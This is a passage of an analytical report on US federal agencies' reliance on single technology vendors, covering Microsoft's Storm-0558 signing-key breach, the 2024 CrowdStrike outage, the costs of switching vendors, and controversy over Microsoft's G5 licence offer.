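In fact, Microsoft had found no crash dump containing the key. It realized this soon after publishing the post, and told the Board in November 2023 that the explanation was inaccurate. It corrected the post only on 12 March 2024, more than six months after publishing it and after repeated questions from the Board. When the Board asked how it was deciding whether to issue a correction, Microsoft replied that the answer would reveal confidential legal advice.

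Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". Its correction said that neither the known harm nor its advice to customers had changed, and that its leading theory was still that staff mistakes had allowed the key to leak. The Board disagreed that the errors were immaterial, with good reason, because an authorizing official who relied on Microsoft's post between September and March would have believed that the company had found and fixed the flaw.

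Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, including that an insider had stolen it when it was created and that an attacker had broken the encryption with a quantum computer. When the Board finished its review, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The Board also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

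Storm-0558 had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network earlier, between April and August 2021. Microsoft believes that the group had already compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020, and that Microsoft then gave the engineer access to its network. The intruders looked at documents about identity systems. Microsoft thinks this break-in was probably connected to the 2023 attack, mainly because it knows of no other time the group got in, but it has no direct evidence.

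The repair was therefore incomplete. Microsoft had disabled the stolen key and corrected the flaw that let it give access to official mail, so the same attack would not work again, but it could not show that it had closed the route by which the key was stolen. Agencies also could not limit the risk themselves, as they had with Orion by disconnecting it from the internet and monitoring it closely.

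### Why the Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate

The Board gave seven grounds for its judgment:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that allowed the attack to succeed.
2. It did not detect the loss of its key and had to learn of the attack from a customer.
3. Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 it failed to notice that a laptop from a newly acquired company was compromised before letting it connect to the corporate network.
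5. It did not correct its inaccurate public statements promptly.
6. Other state hackers got into its corporate email, source code and internal systems, in a breach it disclosed in January 2024.
7. Its products are so widespread and so important that it must meet the highest standards.

The Board accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable, and based its criticism on the pattern. It argued that the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys, finished automating the rotation, or set up an alert for old keys. Without the validation flaw, the attackers could not have used the key against the State or Commerce Departments.

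A verdict on a company's culture is harder to prove than a technical fault. The Board's best evidence is the decisions Microsoft made knowingly. Microsoft stopped rotating keys after an outage without putting something safer in place, and it left a false explanation online for months. The validation flaw looks more like an ordinary mistake between teams.

The Board's comparison of Microsoft with other cloud companies matters most to an agency considering another vendor. Google had linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 with Operation Aurora. In that 2009 campaign, hackers attacked Google and more than two dozen other companies and targeted login systems. The Board found that the major cloud companies other than Microsoft had since redesigned their systems to resist this kind of attack.

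| Company | Its protection | Microsoft's position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Records tokens in a database where possible, so that it can reject any it did not issue | Accepted tokens it had never issued |
| Google | Rotates keys automatically where possible | Had stopped rotating consumer keys |
| Amazon Web Services | Signs each request so that it permits only one specific action | Used tokens that worked for whoever held them |
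| Oracle | Gives each customer its own pair of keys | Used one key for all consumer accounts and, because of the flaw, for organizations too |

These descriptions come from the companies' own meetings with the Board, and all three compete with Microsoft. The comparison also covers only login systems, and a company with well-designed tokens can still be weak elsewhere. Google's databases could not check tokens for outside services that relied on its logins. The Board established that practical protections against this attack existed and that Microsoft's largest rivals were using them, but it did not claim that agencies would have been safer overall with another vendor.

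### What the Board asked the government to do

Most of the 25 recommendations are for Microsoft or for cloud companies in general. The first two ask Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reform with deadlines. They also ask its leaders to consider prioritizing security work over new features until they have made substantial improvements. Seven recommendations are only for government bodies, and a few others assign part of the work to the government.

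Some of the Board's recommendations to the government would place serious checks on vendors. The Board wanted CISA to find out each year which security practices the major cloud companies followed and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. It also wanted CISA and OMB to consider contract terms requiring cloud companies to report attacks by foreign states.

The Board asked FedRAMP to set a minimum standard for re-examining old approvals, with attention to products that agencies had since widely adopted. It also asked FedRAMP to require vendors to provide free logs showing who had opened sensitive data, including the vendors' own staff.

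Of the Board's recommendations, the one for special reviews comes closest to putting a vendor's place at risk. After an especially serious event, FedRAMP would bring together government security experts to examine a product it had already approved and help it decide whether to continue the approval. But the Board described the reviewers' job as recommending improvements.

The board did not recommend that agencies stop using Microsoft, move some of their email elsewhere, delay new purchases or prepare a replacement. It also did not recommend that individual agencies change how they buy or run cloud services, though some had not fully put key cloud security practices in place. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has made 12 recommendations to State, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to do so.

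The Board compared cloud services to electricity and called Microsoft perhaps the most important technology company in the world. It argued that Microsoft's central position obliged the company to put security ahead of financial considerations.

The same facts could instead support dividing the government's email among vendors, so that one stolen key would expose fewer departments. The Board praised a "large, vibrant, and diverse" range of secure cloud services, but it did so to argue for flexible security rules and did not ask agencies to spread their business. It also cited the better protections at rival companies to prove that Microsoft could adopt them, without suggesting that agencies might switch to those rivals.

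It is hard to know why. The Board may have thought it better to fix Microsoft's security than to leave, thought leaving was unrealistic, or seen purchasing as someone else's job. Its assignment covered cloud companies "and their customers", so advice to agencies could have fit within it. Its members included the Pentagon's chief information officer and the federal chief information security officer from OMB, who were well placed to judge what leaving would involve. Yet the report never compares the cost and risk of moving agencies to another vendor with those of staying. It shows that a panel that severely criticized Microsoft assumed agencies would stay, but it offers little evidence that staying was safer.

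### Which recommendations the government carried out

The government acted on several of the recommendations, but it was quicker to create new powers and advisory groups than to publish findings about vendors.

| What the Board wanted | Result |
|---|---|
| Technical advisers for FedRAMP | Carried out in 2024 |
| Special reviews of approved services | FedRAMP has the power; its use is unclear |
| Re-examination of old approvals | Allowed for widely used services, with no minimum standard |
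| Free security logs | Largely carried out by Microsoft for agencies; no consistent standard across companies |
| Stronger federal guidance on tokens and keys | Draft published in December 2025 |
| Yearly public checks by CISA | No published results have come to light |

The technical advisers came first. FedScoop's *GSA taps seven federal tech experts for new FedRAMP advisory group* named the group's first members, officials from GSA, Homeland Security and other agencies. FedRAMP (2024) described the group that June as part of how it ran the programme. But the members had other jobs, and FedRAMP later proposed that they work inside the programme at least four days a week during the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

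Young's July 2024 memo introduced special reviews. FedRAMP's board sets a deadline for each review and helps assemble a group of experts from across the government. The group reports on the product and can recommend changes that the vendor must make to keep its approval. That condition makes the memo stronger than the Cyber Safety Review Board's own wording. FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section IX. Implementation* still lists the memo among the programme's published authorities, but there is no clear public evidence that FedRAMP has held a special review.

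The memo did less about old approvals. It lets FedRAMP's director issue a new central authorization for a service that many agencies have adopted since its first review, so that one office can oversee the risk consistently. The Board had wanted a minimum threshold for deciding which approvals to re-examine, but the memo leaves that choice to FedRAMP, a small office with a long queue of new products and little reason to re-examine old approvals.

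Microsoft had begun to improve its logging before the Board reported, so the Board's recommendations did not prompt the change. The Board wanted cloud companies to keep customers' logs for at least six months by default, which Microsoft's 180-day period roughly matched. It also wanted a task force led by CISA to agree on a minimum standard for the industry. CISA has since written that logging standards still vary between cloud companies, and that short storage periods make forged tokens and stolen keys harder to detect.

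Work on federal guidance continued after a change of administration. A January 2025 executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical security standards, to produce guidelines on cloud companies' tokens and keys. A June 2025 order kept that instruction, according to Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*.

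The result was a draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), which NIST prepared with CISA's help and opened for comment until 30 January 2026. It addresses the kind of forgery that Storm-0558 used, but the Board had asked for changes to the main catalogue of federal security controls, which FedRAMP draws on to review products. Separate guidance can help cloud companies improve without requiring them to do so for approval.

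The yearly checks would have given agencies the best evidence of whether Microsoft had caught up with its rivals. CISA has discussed token protection and key management with cloud companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry. Those talks may have led to improvements, but an agency deciding whether to renew a contract cannot use them to compare vendors. It still needs the public, company-by-company results that the Board asked CISA to provide.

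## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Shortly after midnight in Washington on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, and Windows computers around the world began to crash. Microsoft estimated that the update hit about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) briefing. Federal agencies were among the customers affected.

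The outage came from a faulty update rather than from spying, and no email was stolen. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes and soon knew what had gone wrong. Agencies therefore had better reasons to keep Falcon than to keep Orion or Microsoft's email.

### Why Falcon runs deep inside Windows

Falcon is endpoint security software that runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer to detect and block attacks. Part of the sensor is a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls memory, files and running programs. From there, the driver can detect when programs start and files change anywhere on the computer, and block malicious programs before they run. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the driver also loads early in start-up to catch malware that runs before ordinary programs do.

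But mistakes in the kernel are much more serious. Windows can close an ordinary program that tries to read memory it shouldn't and keep running, but the same mistake in a kernel driver can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. New versions of the sensor contained program code, and the company released them in stages, starting with its own computers. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent "rapid response content", small data files listing new attack patterns for the sensor to look for. It did not stage these releases, and customers had much less control over them. An agency that stayed a version behind could still receive a faulty content file on the day CrowdStrike released it.

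### How one file crashed Windows

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The new detection's definition listed 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. A rule that checked the 21st value would make the sensor read past the end of the list of inputs.

For almost five months, no rule required the sensor to read the 21st value. CrowdStrike's tests and its first four live rules used a wildcard in that position, so anything would match and the sensor did not need to look up the value. On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which required a specific value there. CrowdStrike's checking program, the Content Validator, passed that rule because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor then tried to read a value that did not exist,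 and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike could have prevented this by comparing the two counts when it built the sensor, or by making the sensor check that a value existed before reading it. It could also have repeated, for each new rule, the stress test it ran with a trial rule in March. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company relied on the March test, the validator and the success of the earlier rules.

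A staged release would have limited the damage even if every other check had failed, because CrowdStrike could have stopped it after the first few crashes. The company already released new sensor versions in stages but had not done the same for content files.

### Why many machines needed repair by hand

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27. Computers that were off or disconnected for that whole period were not affected. In Washington it was between midnight and 1:30 a.m., so an office laptop shut down for the night was safer than a server or desktop left running.

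Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Falcon stores its content files on the computer's disk, and its driver loads so early that a machine could read the bad file and crash again before downloading the good one. Some machines recovered after several restarts, as Cho and colleagues noted, but others needed further work. CrowdStrike and Microsoft released tools to help.

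Repairing even a small share of an organization's computers could take a lot of staff time. In Dallas, a couple of hundred of the city's 15,000 devices went down, and technicians spent the day restarting them manually, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News. Tennessee used its National Guard to help restore state systems by hand and had most public-facing services back by the end of the weekend, according to the state government's *CrowdStrike Outage Restored* (2024).

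CrowdStrike reported that by the afternoon of 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

### Effects on federal agencies

The Social Security Administration seems to have had the most trouble. MeriTalk reported that the agency closed all its offices to the public on Friday 19 July and reopened them on Monday. Most of the other details come from statements agencies gave to reporters on the first day, collected in FedScoop's *Federal agencies affected by worldwide IT outage* and Federal News Network's *Crowdstrike outage*.

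| Agency | Known effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | All offices closed; some online services unavailable | Offices reopened on 22 July |
| Patent and Trademark Office | Some employees' computers out of action | All affected staff back online by 26 July |
| Justice Department, including the FBI | Blue error screens for some staff | Repairs began on 19 July; end date unknown |
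| Homeland Security | Some staff unable to log in to desktops; some problems at its emergency management agency, FEMA | Staff used phones and web applications; end date unknown |
| Treasury | Brief disruption to tax agency systems; payments continued | Quickly resolved |
| State Department | One help-desk service down | Restored the same day |
| Education Department | Callers had trouble getting through | Restored the same day |
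| Veterans Affairs | Service desk partly unable to take calls; no known effect on health care | Reportedly resolved the same day |

The Justice Department's technology office called the problem "significant" and could not estimate when it would end, according to Good Morning America (2024). Staff could still read email on phones and iPads, and a source told ABC News there was no sign that the problem had affected law enforcement in the field. One unit of the agency that runs Medicare (CMS) lost its sign-in services and Office 365 but restored them by the end of the day, according to CMS's *ESS Unplanned Outage* (2024).

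NASA and the Federal Trade Commission also reported problems with Microsoft products. The Energy Department's website was down that morning, though the department did not confirm the cause. The Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Transportation Security Administration and the Postal Service said their operations were unaffected.

First-day statements from press offices probably understate the disruption. Six days later, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) was still arranging repair appointments and let affected employees claim up to four hours of outage-related time for that day, according to USPTO's *July 25, 2024* (2024). USPTO's *CrowdStrike Outage Resolved* (2024) announced the next day that everyone was back online.

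### Emergency call centres

The outage also disrupted 911 centres, which state and local governments run. In Phoenix and Portland, people could still call for help, but staff had to handle calls without computerized dispatch. Alaska's state troopers gave out other numbers to call, and so did police in Middletown, Ohio, where 911 calls were not getting through. In Columbus, Ohio, firefighters stopped receiving dispatch information in their vehicles. These cases come from the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), which found that telephone networks kept working.

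A White House official told reporters on Friday afternoon that 911 centres could again receive and process calls. The outage had still put lives at risk in a way that the two espionage cases had not, even though it wasn't caused by an attack.

### How the government responded

CISA helped agencies and companies recover, and warned that criminals were using the confusion to send phishing messages. It issued an alert on 19 July and updated it until 6 August. The CRS account of the government's response mentions no order to suspend Falcon. Such an order would have done little good by the time agencies opened on Friday morning. CISA also had a stake in the product because it had chosen CrowdStrike in 2021 to provide endpoint protection for civilian agencies.

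Some officials drew a wider lesson about relying on one supplier. Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, spoke that day of the "risks of consolidation". Senator Eric Schmitt asked the Pentagon for a briefing and argued that government systems needed backups and more competition among vendors. Others blamed dependence on Microsoft, whose operating system had crashed.

In September, GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) compared the outage with the SolarWinds attack, because both had spread through software that customers trusted. GAO blamed the CrowdStrike crash on human error and repeated its earlier advice on managing suppliers, testing software, planning for interruptions and sharing information. The advice on planning applied most directly here, because an agency can prepare to work without its computers even though it can't prevent a vendor's mistake. Agencies had yet to carry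 out 528 of the 1,624 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010.

A House subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike senior vice president, Adam Meyers, on 24 September. The senior Democrat, Eric Swalwell, said that "we need CrowdStrike to be effective and successful", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *An Outage Strikes* (2025). He wanted the company to learn from Symantec, a rival whose faulty update had crashed computers in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually, moved code out of the kernel and made crashed machines recover automatically. CrowdStrike could have adopted those protections long before 2024.

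The committee's chairman, Mark Green, accepted that mistakes happen but said one of this size must not happen again. Meyers described the company's new testing and gradual releases. In December, CRS suggested that Congress could have CISA investigate the outage, or have NIST recommend minimum standards for testing and releasing updates. Both ideas were meant to make updates safer for customers who would keep using the same vendors.

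### Separate questions about CrowdStrike's sales

CrowdStrike disclosed in June 2025 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked it for information. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike faces federal scrutiny following global Windows outage* (2025) presented this mainly as an investigation of the outage. But the requests also covered how the company reported revenue and recurring subscriptions from certain customers, and related matters, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report. Other government authorities had sent separate inquiries about the outage.

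In November 2023, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told investors about a large federal sale. Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike, Carahsoft Made Deal to Sell Software IRS Didn't Buy* (2024) reports that he was referring to a $32 million order from Carahsoft, a company that resells technology to agencies, and that the Internal Revenue Service never bought the software.

The tax agency order came months before the outage and has no bearing on whether Falcon is safe to run. CrowdStrike's note does not name the customers involved in the federal requests, so it does not show that investigators are asking about that order. As of March 2026, the company said it was cooperating and reported no charges or findings from the Justice Department or the SEC.

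### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's repairs addressed both the fault and the way it had spread. Within eight days the company had added a check, run whenever it built a sensor, that the number of inputs matched, and had confirmed that no other detection had the same mismatch. It made the sensor check that a value existed before reading it, and planned to send that fix to customers by 9 August. It began testing every new rule, using specific values in every field.

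CrowdStrike now releases new content to a small group of machines first and watches for problems before releasing it more widely. Customers can choose when and where to install it, so an agency can hold an update back from its most important machines until others have tried it. Doing so delays those machines' protection against new attacks. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

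Falcon still uses a kernel driver. CrowdStrike said it would move functions out of the kernel as Windows allowed, but added that Windows could not yet support a strong security product without some kernel access. CrowdStrike's repairs made another mass crash much less likely, but an error in the driver could still crash a computer.

### Whether customers left

It is uncertain whether any federal agency dropped Falcon because of the outage. CrowdStrike's total sales show that customers as a whole did not leave in large numbers, but the company is so large that losing a few agencies would barely change the total.

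| Date | Annual recurring revenue | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | $4.24 billion | 23% |
| 31 January 2026 | $5.25 billion | 24% |
| 31 July 2026 | $5.84 billion | 25% |

The first two rows come from CrowdStrike's annual report for the year to January 2026, and the third from the quarterly results of CrowdStrike (2026). The annual report gives net retention as 115% in January 2026, up from 112% a year earlier. Customers from the year before were therefore paying 15% more in total, after subtracting those who had left or cut back. Because this figure includes increased spending by some customers, it can hide the departure of others. Gross retention, which excludes those increases, would be a better test, but CrowdStrike describes it only as "high" in the report.

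CrowdStrike also offered discounts, extra products and longer subscriptions to keep its customers. It acknowledged slower sales and delayed purchasing decisions. Its subscriptions generally last one to three years, so some customers who wanted to leave could not do so immediately without breaking a contract. But by July 2026, two years after the outage, many of them had been free to leave.

CrowdStrike's growth in 2026 is weaker evidence that customers forgave it, because demand for security products was rising anyway. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s post-Mythos surge* (2026) attributes much of the new business to alarm over Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic with strong hacking abilities. In November CrowdStrike reported quarterly revenue of $1.58 billion, up 28.3%, and agreed to buy another security company, Zscaler. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler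 Deal* (2026) attributes CrowdStrike's growth partly to customers moving more of their security work onto Falcon, which increases the dependence on one supplier that Neuberger and Schmitt had warned about.

Germany's federal cybersecurity office found that 10% of organizations there affected by the outage were dropping their current security vendor's products, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. Leaving was therefore possible for at least some customers, though most of those surveyed did not leave.

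### Why an outage is a weaker reason to leave than a breach

The CrowdStrike outage was obvious at once, and most of the harm ended when the computers worked again. After a breach, intruders may still be inside undetected, and stolen information cannot be recovered. Microsoft could not explain how Storm-0558 had obtained its signing key, but CrowdStrike identified the bad file within hours and published a full technical explanation in 18 days. Agencies could then judge whether the repairs matched the fault.

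The gap in protection was a strong reason not to suspend Falcon while criminals were trying to exploit the outage, but a weaker reason to renew the contract a year or two later. An agency with time to plan can install a competing product before it removes the old one. CrowdStrike led the market in 2023 with only 17.7% of sales, so other products were available. The case for renewal therefore depends on the quality of CrowdStrike's repairs and the cost of switching.

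Moving to a competitor would not necessarily prevent another outage. Windows security products commonly use kernel drivers, and Symantec had a similar failure in 2007. An agency could reduce the risk more reliably by running different products on different groups of computers, so that one bad update could not stop them all. It would then have to pay for, manage and monitor two products.

At the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked members to imagine what a skilled foreign government could do, given how much damage a routine update had caused. This bug would have been of limited use to such an attacker, because it let the sensor read the wrong memory but not write to it. But the SolarWinds attackers had already used a trusted update to get into federal networks. Gradual releases are good at catching a file that crashes computers but less likely to catch a hidden backdoor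 that causes no visible trouble, like the one in Orion.

If agencies kept Falcon, that would be poor evidence that they were locked in, because a customer with good alternatives might reasonably have kept it too. It would show that agencies were willing to forgive one serious mistake when the vendor could explain and repair it, but they might respond differently to a vendor that kept making such mistakes or could not find the cause.

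## Bundled licences and the cost of switching

An agency that drops Falcon has to put another security program on each computer. Leaving Microsoft is a bigger job because the company may supply an agency's email, documents, logins, security tools and operating system, many of them sold together under one licence. Agencies may have stayed because they were satisfied or because leaving would have cost too much. Knowing what they would have had to pay helps to tell which.

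### What an agency pays to leave

Moving the data is the most obvious expense. The agency must copy years of email and files to the new system, keep legally required records, and recreate the permissions that control who can open what. The contract can add to this expense. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024), an audit of six agencies, reports that one agency had to pay a contractor to regain ownership of its own data when the contract ended.

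The login system is harder to replace than email. Programs across the agency, including some from other vendors, use it to check who a user is and what they may open, so the agency would have to reconnect each program to the new system and test it. In 2020 CISA made agencies disconnect Orion but not AD FS, Microsoft's sign-on software. An agency that moved its email but kept Microsoft's logins would still depend on Microsoft to protect its signing keys.

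Staff have to learn the new programs, and so do the specialists who run and defend them. The State Department team that caught Storm-0558 had years of experience with Microsoft mailboxes, and some of that experience would help little with another vendor's system.

Licence terms can also penalize a customer for moving. Three of the agencies in GAO's audit had to buy licences again when they moved software from their own machines to the cloud. Two faced extra fees for using a vendor's software on another company's cloud, and three said a vendor had required or encouraged them to use its own cloud. GAO did not name the vendors, and its sample was too small to represent the whole government.

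Officials at the five affected agencies told GAO that they had encountered few such restrictions and that the effects had not been a significant problem. Some had avoided the extra costs by keeping contracts with several cloud companies or by buying licences from another supplier. This is evidence against the view that licence terms are the main reason agencies stay with their vendors. But none of the agencies could say how much the restrictions had cost, so their officials were not well placed to judge how significant the effects were.

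Some agencies were stuck with their provider even without restrictive licence terms. Their officials told GAO that the agencies had set up their software to work with one large cloud provider, and that changing it to work with another would be "cost prohibitive".

Bundles make it hard to work out what an agency would save by leaving a vendor. GAO's *Federal Software Licenses* (2024) reports that six agencies, including the Defense Department and Veterans Affairs, could not give prices for individual products because their agreements did not price them separately. The Commerce Department listed about 140 Microsoft products without identifying which cost the most. An agency that replaces one product in a bundle may save nothing if it still needs the rest.

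Finally, the agency is vulnerable while it switches. It may have to pay for and run both systems for months, and defend both with staff who are new to one of them. A wrong setting could let an attacker in or lock employees out.

### When leaving is worth the cost

An agency gains by leaving when the expected loss it avoids over a period is greater than the cost of moving plus the risk of the move. As a formula, it should leave if

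(p₁ − p₂) × L × T > C + (q × L)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly chances of a serious breach with the old vendor and the new one, L is the loss from such a breach, and T is the number of years. C is the cost of moving, and q is the chance that the move itself causes a breach. If one product costs more to run than the other, the difference also belongs in the sum.

Suppose an agency with 50,000 employees is looking five years ahead. All the numbers in this example are invented. The yearly chance of a serious breach is 10% with its current vendor and 5% with a competitor, and a breach would cost $200 million. Switching would cost $60 million and carry a 5% chance of causing a breach.

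The agency would avoid an expected loss of $50 million by leaving, but it would spend $60 million on the move and take on a risk valued at another $10 million. It would end up $20 million worse off, so it should stay, even though its current vendor is twice as likely to suffer a breach.

The answer changes if a breach also harms other agencies. Stolen email from one department can reveal another's plans, and intruders can use a trusted official's account to deceive people elsewhere. Suppose this harm adds $200 million to the cost of each breach.

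| | Agency alone | Whole government |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one breach | $200 million | $400 million |
| Expected loss avoided over five years | $50 million | $100 million |
| Cost of moving | $60 million | $60 million |
| Risk of the move | $10 million | $20 million |
| Result of leaving | $20 million worse off | $20 million better off |

The government as a whole should want the agency to switch vendors, but the agency would pay for the switch from its own budget and has good reason to stay. Congress or OMB could change the agency's decision by contributing more than $20 million to the cost.

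Other agencies could gain in ways not shown in the table. They could copy the first agency's migration plan, and the vendor might improve its security for everyone if it saw that customers could leave. They could also lose, because sharing documents and watching for attacks are easier when everyone uses the same system. A central office would have to weigh these gains and losses.

The hardest number to find is the difference in risk between the vendors. In this example, the agency should switch only if the competitor cuts the yearly chance of a breach by more than 7 percentage points, while the government gains from any cut above 4 points. Yearly public checks of the kind the Cyber Safety Review Board wanted from CISA could help officials estimate the difference in risk.

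High switching costs also let the vendor raise its prices. This agency would lose $20 million by leaving, so the vendor could charge it up to $4 million more a year, or $80 per employee, before leaving became cheaper.

Each product that an agency installs, connects to its logins and teaches its staff to use also makes a later switch more expensive. Microsoft's critics accuse it of having deliberately used this effect in 2021.

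### Microsoft's White House Offer

Microsoft had spent years trying to persuade agencies to upgrade from G3 to G5, the licence bundle with its advanced security tools. G5's retail price was nearly 60% higher, and many agencies already paid other vendors for some of the same protections. ProPublica's account of how this changed is based on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees, most of whom spoke anonymously.

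The SolarWinds attack drew attention to the tools that G3 customers lacked. At a hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether those tools were a profit centre. Smith replied that everything the company did, apart from its philanthropy, was designed to generate a return. Microsoft soon offered agencies a free year of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks, but fewer took it up than the company had hoped.

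Anne Neuberger of the White House then asked Smith for an initiative to announce at a cybersecurity summit in August 2021. The administration wanted Microsoft to add its advanced security tools to the licences agencies already had. Microsoft was unwilling to give the tools away permanently, so Smith's team proposed providing them free for a limited time. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services to help the government upgrade its security.

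Microsoft's sales teams called the result the White House Offer. An agency that accepted got G5's security features free for up to a year, along with Microsoft consultants to install them. One proposal gave the consultants desks, phones and network access inside the agency, where they would also train employees. Salespeople cited the White House connection in their pitches. In June 2022, a Microsoft representative told Veterans Affairs that the company was offering free help "in conjunction with the White House".

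Former salespeople said the installation work was meant to make the upgrades "sticky". They expected few customers to undo it when the free period ended. Three people who worked in sales said Wes Anderson, a Microsoft vice president, asked staff to forecast which Defense Department customers would become paying G5 users. Microsoft replied that companies in nearly every industry make forecasts.

When agencies renewed their agreements in 2022 and 2023, every Defense Department customer that had accepted the offer, including all the military services, moved to G5 and began paying for it, according to the former salespeople. Many civilian agencies did the same.

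Microsoft also used the upgrade to displace competitors. Its salespeople advised agencies to drop other companies' security products because G5 made them redundant, a strategy staff called "take-out". Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said that one upgrade could typically displace half a dozen vendors or more. Executives at the security firms Trellix and Proofpoint told ProPublica that their companies had lost federal business after the deals. Microsoft also expected to gain in cloud computing, because the new tools ran on Azure, its pay-by-use cloud platform.

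An agency that wanted to return to G3 after the free year would have had to buy the products it had removed again, reinstall them and retrain its staff. Before the offer, it could have refused G5 without doing any of this. So by the time agencies had to decide whether to pay for G5, Microsoft had raised the cost of choosing a competitor.

The earlier Advanced Audit trial suggests how much the installation help mattered. Microsoft offered a free year both times, but agencies responded much more strongly when the offer included consultants. The comparison is imperfect because the second offer also included more products, and President Biden had ordered agencies to strengthen their defences in May 2021. But if the work of installing a free product put agencies off, the work of removing a product and installing a replacement would too.

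### Objections from lawyers and replies from officials

Agencies usually choose products through competition, and federal rules limit what they may accept for free from companies that want their business. Microsoft said it provided the consultants under written agreements that it would not be paid for their work, which the law allows. It treated the G5 upgrades as a 100% discount on contracts that agencies already had.

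Eve Lyon, a government attorney who worked on federal procurement for four decades, thought the agreements might make the consulting technically legal but not right. She said the upgrades, unlike a free sample in a shop, changed how an agency worked and made it expensive to switch vendors. Jessica Tillipman, of George Washington University Law School, said the free services let the government bypass competition and locked it in for future purchases. She suggested that the government consider restricting free technology services.

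James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, went further and argued that the offer might have broken the rule against accepting gratuities, which officials normally apply to gifts such as meals and sports tickets. He compared the offer to a carmaker lending an agency a fleet for a year in the hope of selling it the cars. However, he knew of no earlier case that had applied the rule this way.

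Christopher Sagers, an antitrust professor at Cleveland State University, thought Microsoft may have violated antitrust law by using its dominant position to shut out competitors, making its product hard to remove before they could bid.

Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, replied that the company was answering an urgent request from the administration. Agencies were free to use other vendors, and Microsoft had no guarantee that they would renew. He said agencies kept the upgrades because the products performed well. He also said G5 had sold slowly before SolarWinds because agencies wrongly believed they were already secure enough.

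Faehl also initially said that the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust concerns. Tim Wu, then an adviser to Biden on competition, denied this. He recalled a short, informal call with Smith in which he made clear that the White House could not approve the deal on antitrust grounds. Microsoft then withdrew Faehl's statement and said it had never asked for formal approval.

John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer when the deals were made, said the department had not favoured Microsoft and went ahead because "we knew it worked". A spokesperson said the department had followed procurement law and tested products from several vendors, which it declined to name.

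These replies are partly convincing. The State Department detected Storm-0558 using a log that came with G5, so the bundle did include useful tools. The most critical accounts come from former salespeople, and Sondhi now works for Trellix, one of the competitors that lost business. Agencies would renew whether they were satisfied or trapped, so the renewals fit Sherman's explanation as well as the salespeople's.

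Smith told Congress in June 2024 that public-sector customers "don't want to switch" and wanted Microsoft to get its security right. Ryan Triplette answered in CyberScoop's *Microsoft’s software licensing playbook is a national security risk* that customers have no real choice. Triplette heads the Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, which campaigns against restrictive licences. The Pentagon's test results could help settle this, because Sherman's account would be more convincing if G5 beat the products it replaced.

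The White House told ProPublica that each agency had decided for itself whether to accept the offer. It also said it was broadly concerned about relying too much on one vendor. Each agency could therefore count its own free year as a gain, while nobody was accountable for the effect on the government as a whole.

### One vendor or several

After the SolarWinds attack, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, urged the government to reconsider its dependence on Microsoft before giving it more contracts. The dispute grew in 2024, when the Pentagon drafted a memo that would make all its offices buy E5, the commercial equivalent of G5. The draft called for them to start by 3 June and finish within 12 months on the department's main unclassified network, according to the letter that followed and a report by Federal News Network.

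The upgrade was part of a plan to meet the Pentagon's 2027 target for "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking users and devices after they have logged in. Axios' *Senators express "serious concern" with Pentagon's Microsoft plan* (2024) reported that the memo was still a draft when Wyden and Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator, objected to it.

In a letter to Sherman on 29 May, Schmitt and Wyden (2024) welcomed the spending on security but accused the department of "doubling down on a failed strategy". They argued that if one company supplied most of the Pentagon's office software, security tools, cloud services and operating systems, an enemy might need to breach only that company. A software "monoculture", in which everyone runs the same products, would let one flaw do damage everywhere. They wanted the department to use several vendors and more open-source software, whose code anyone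 can inspect, to limit the "blast area".

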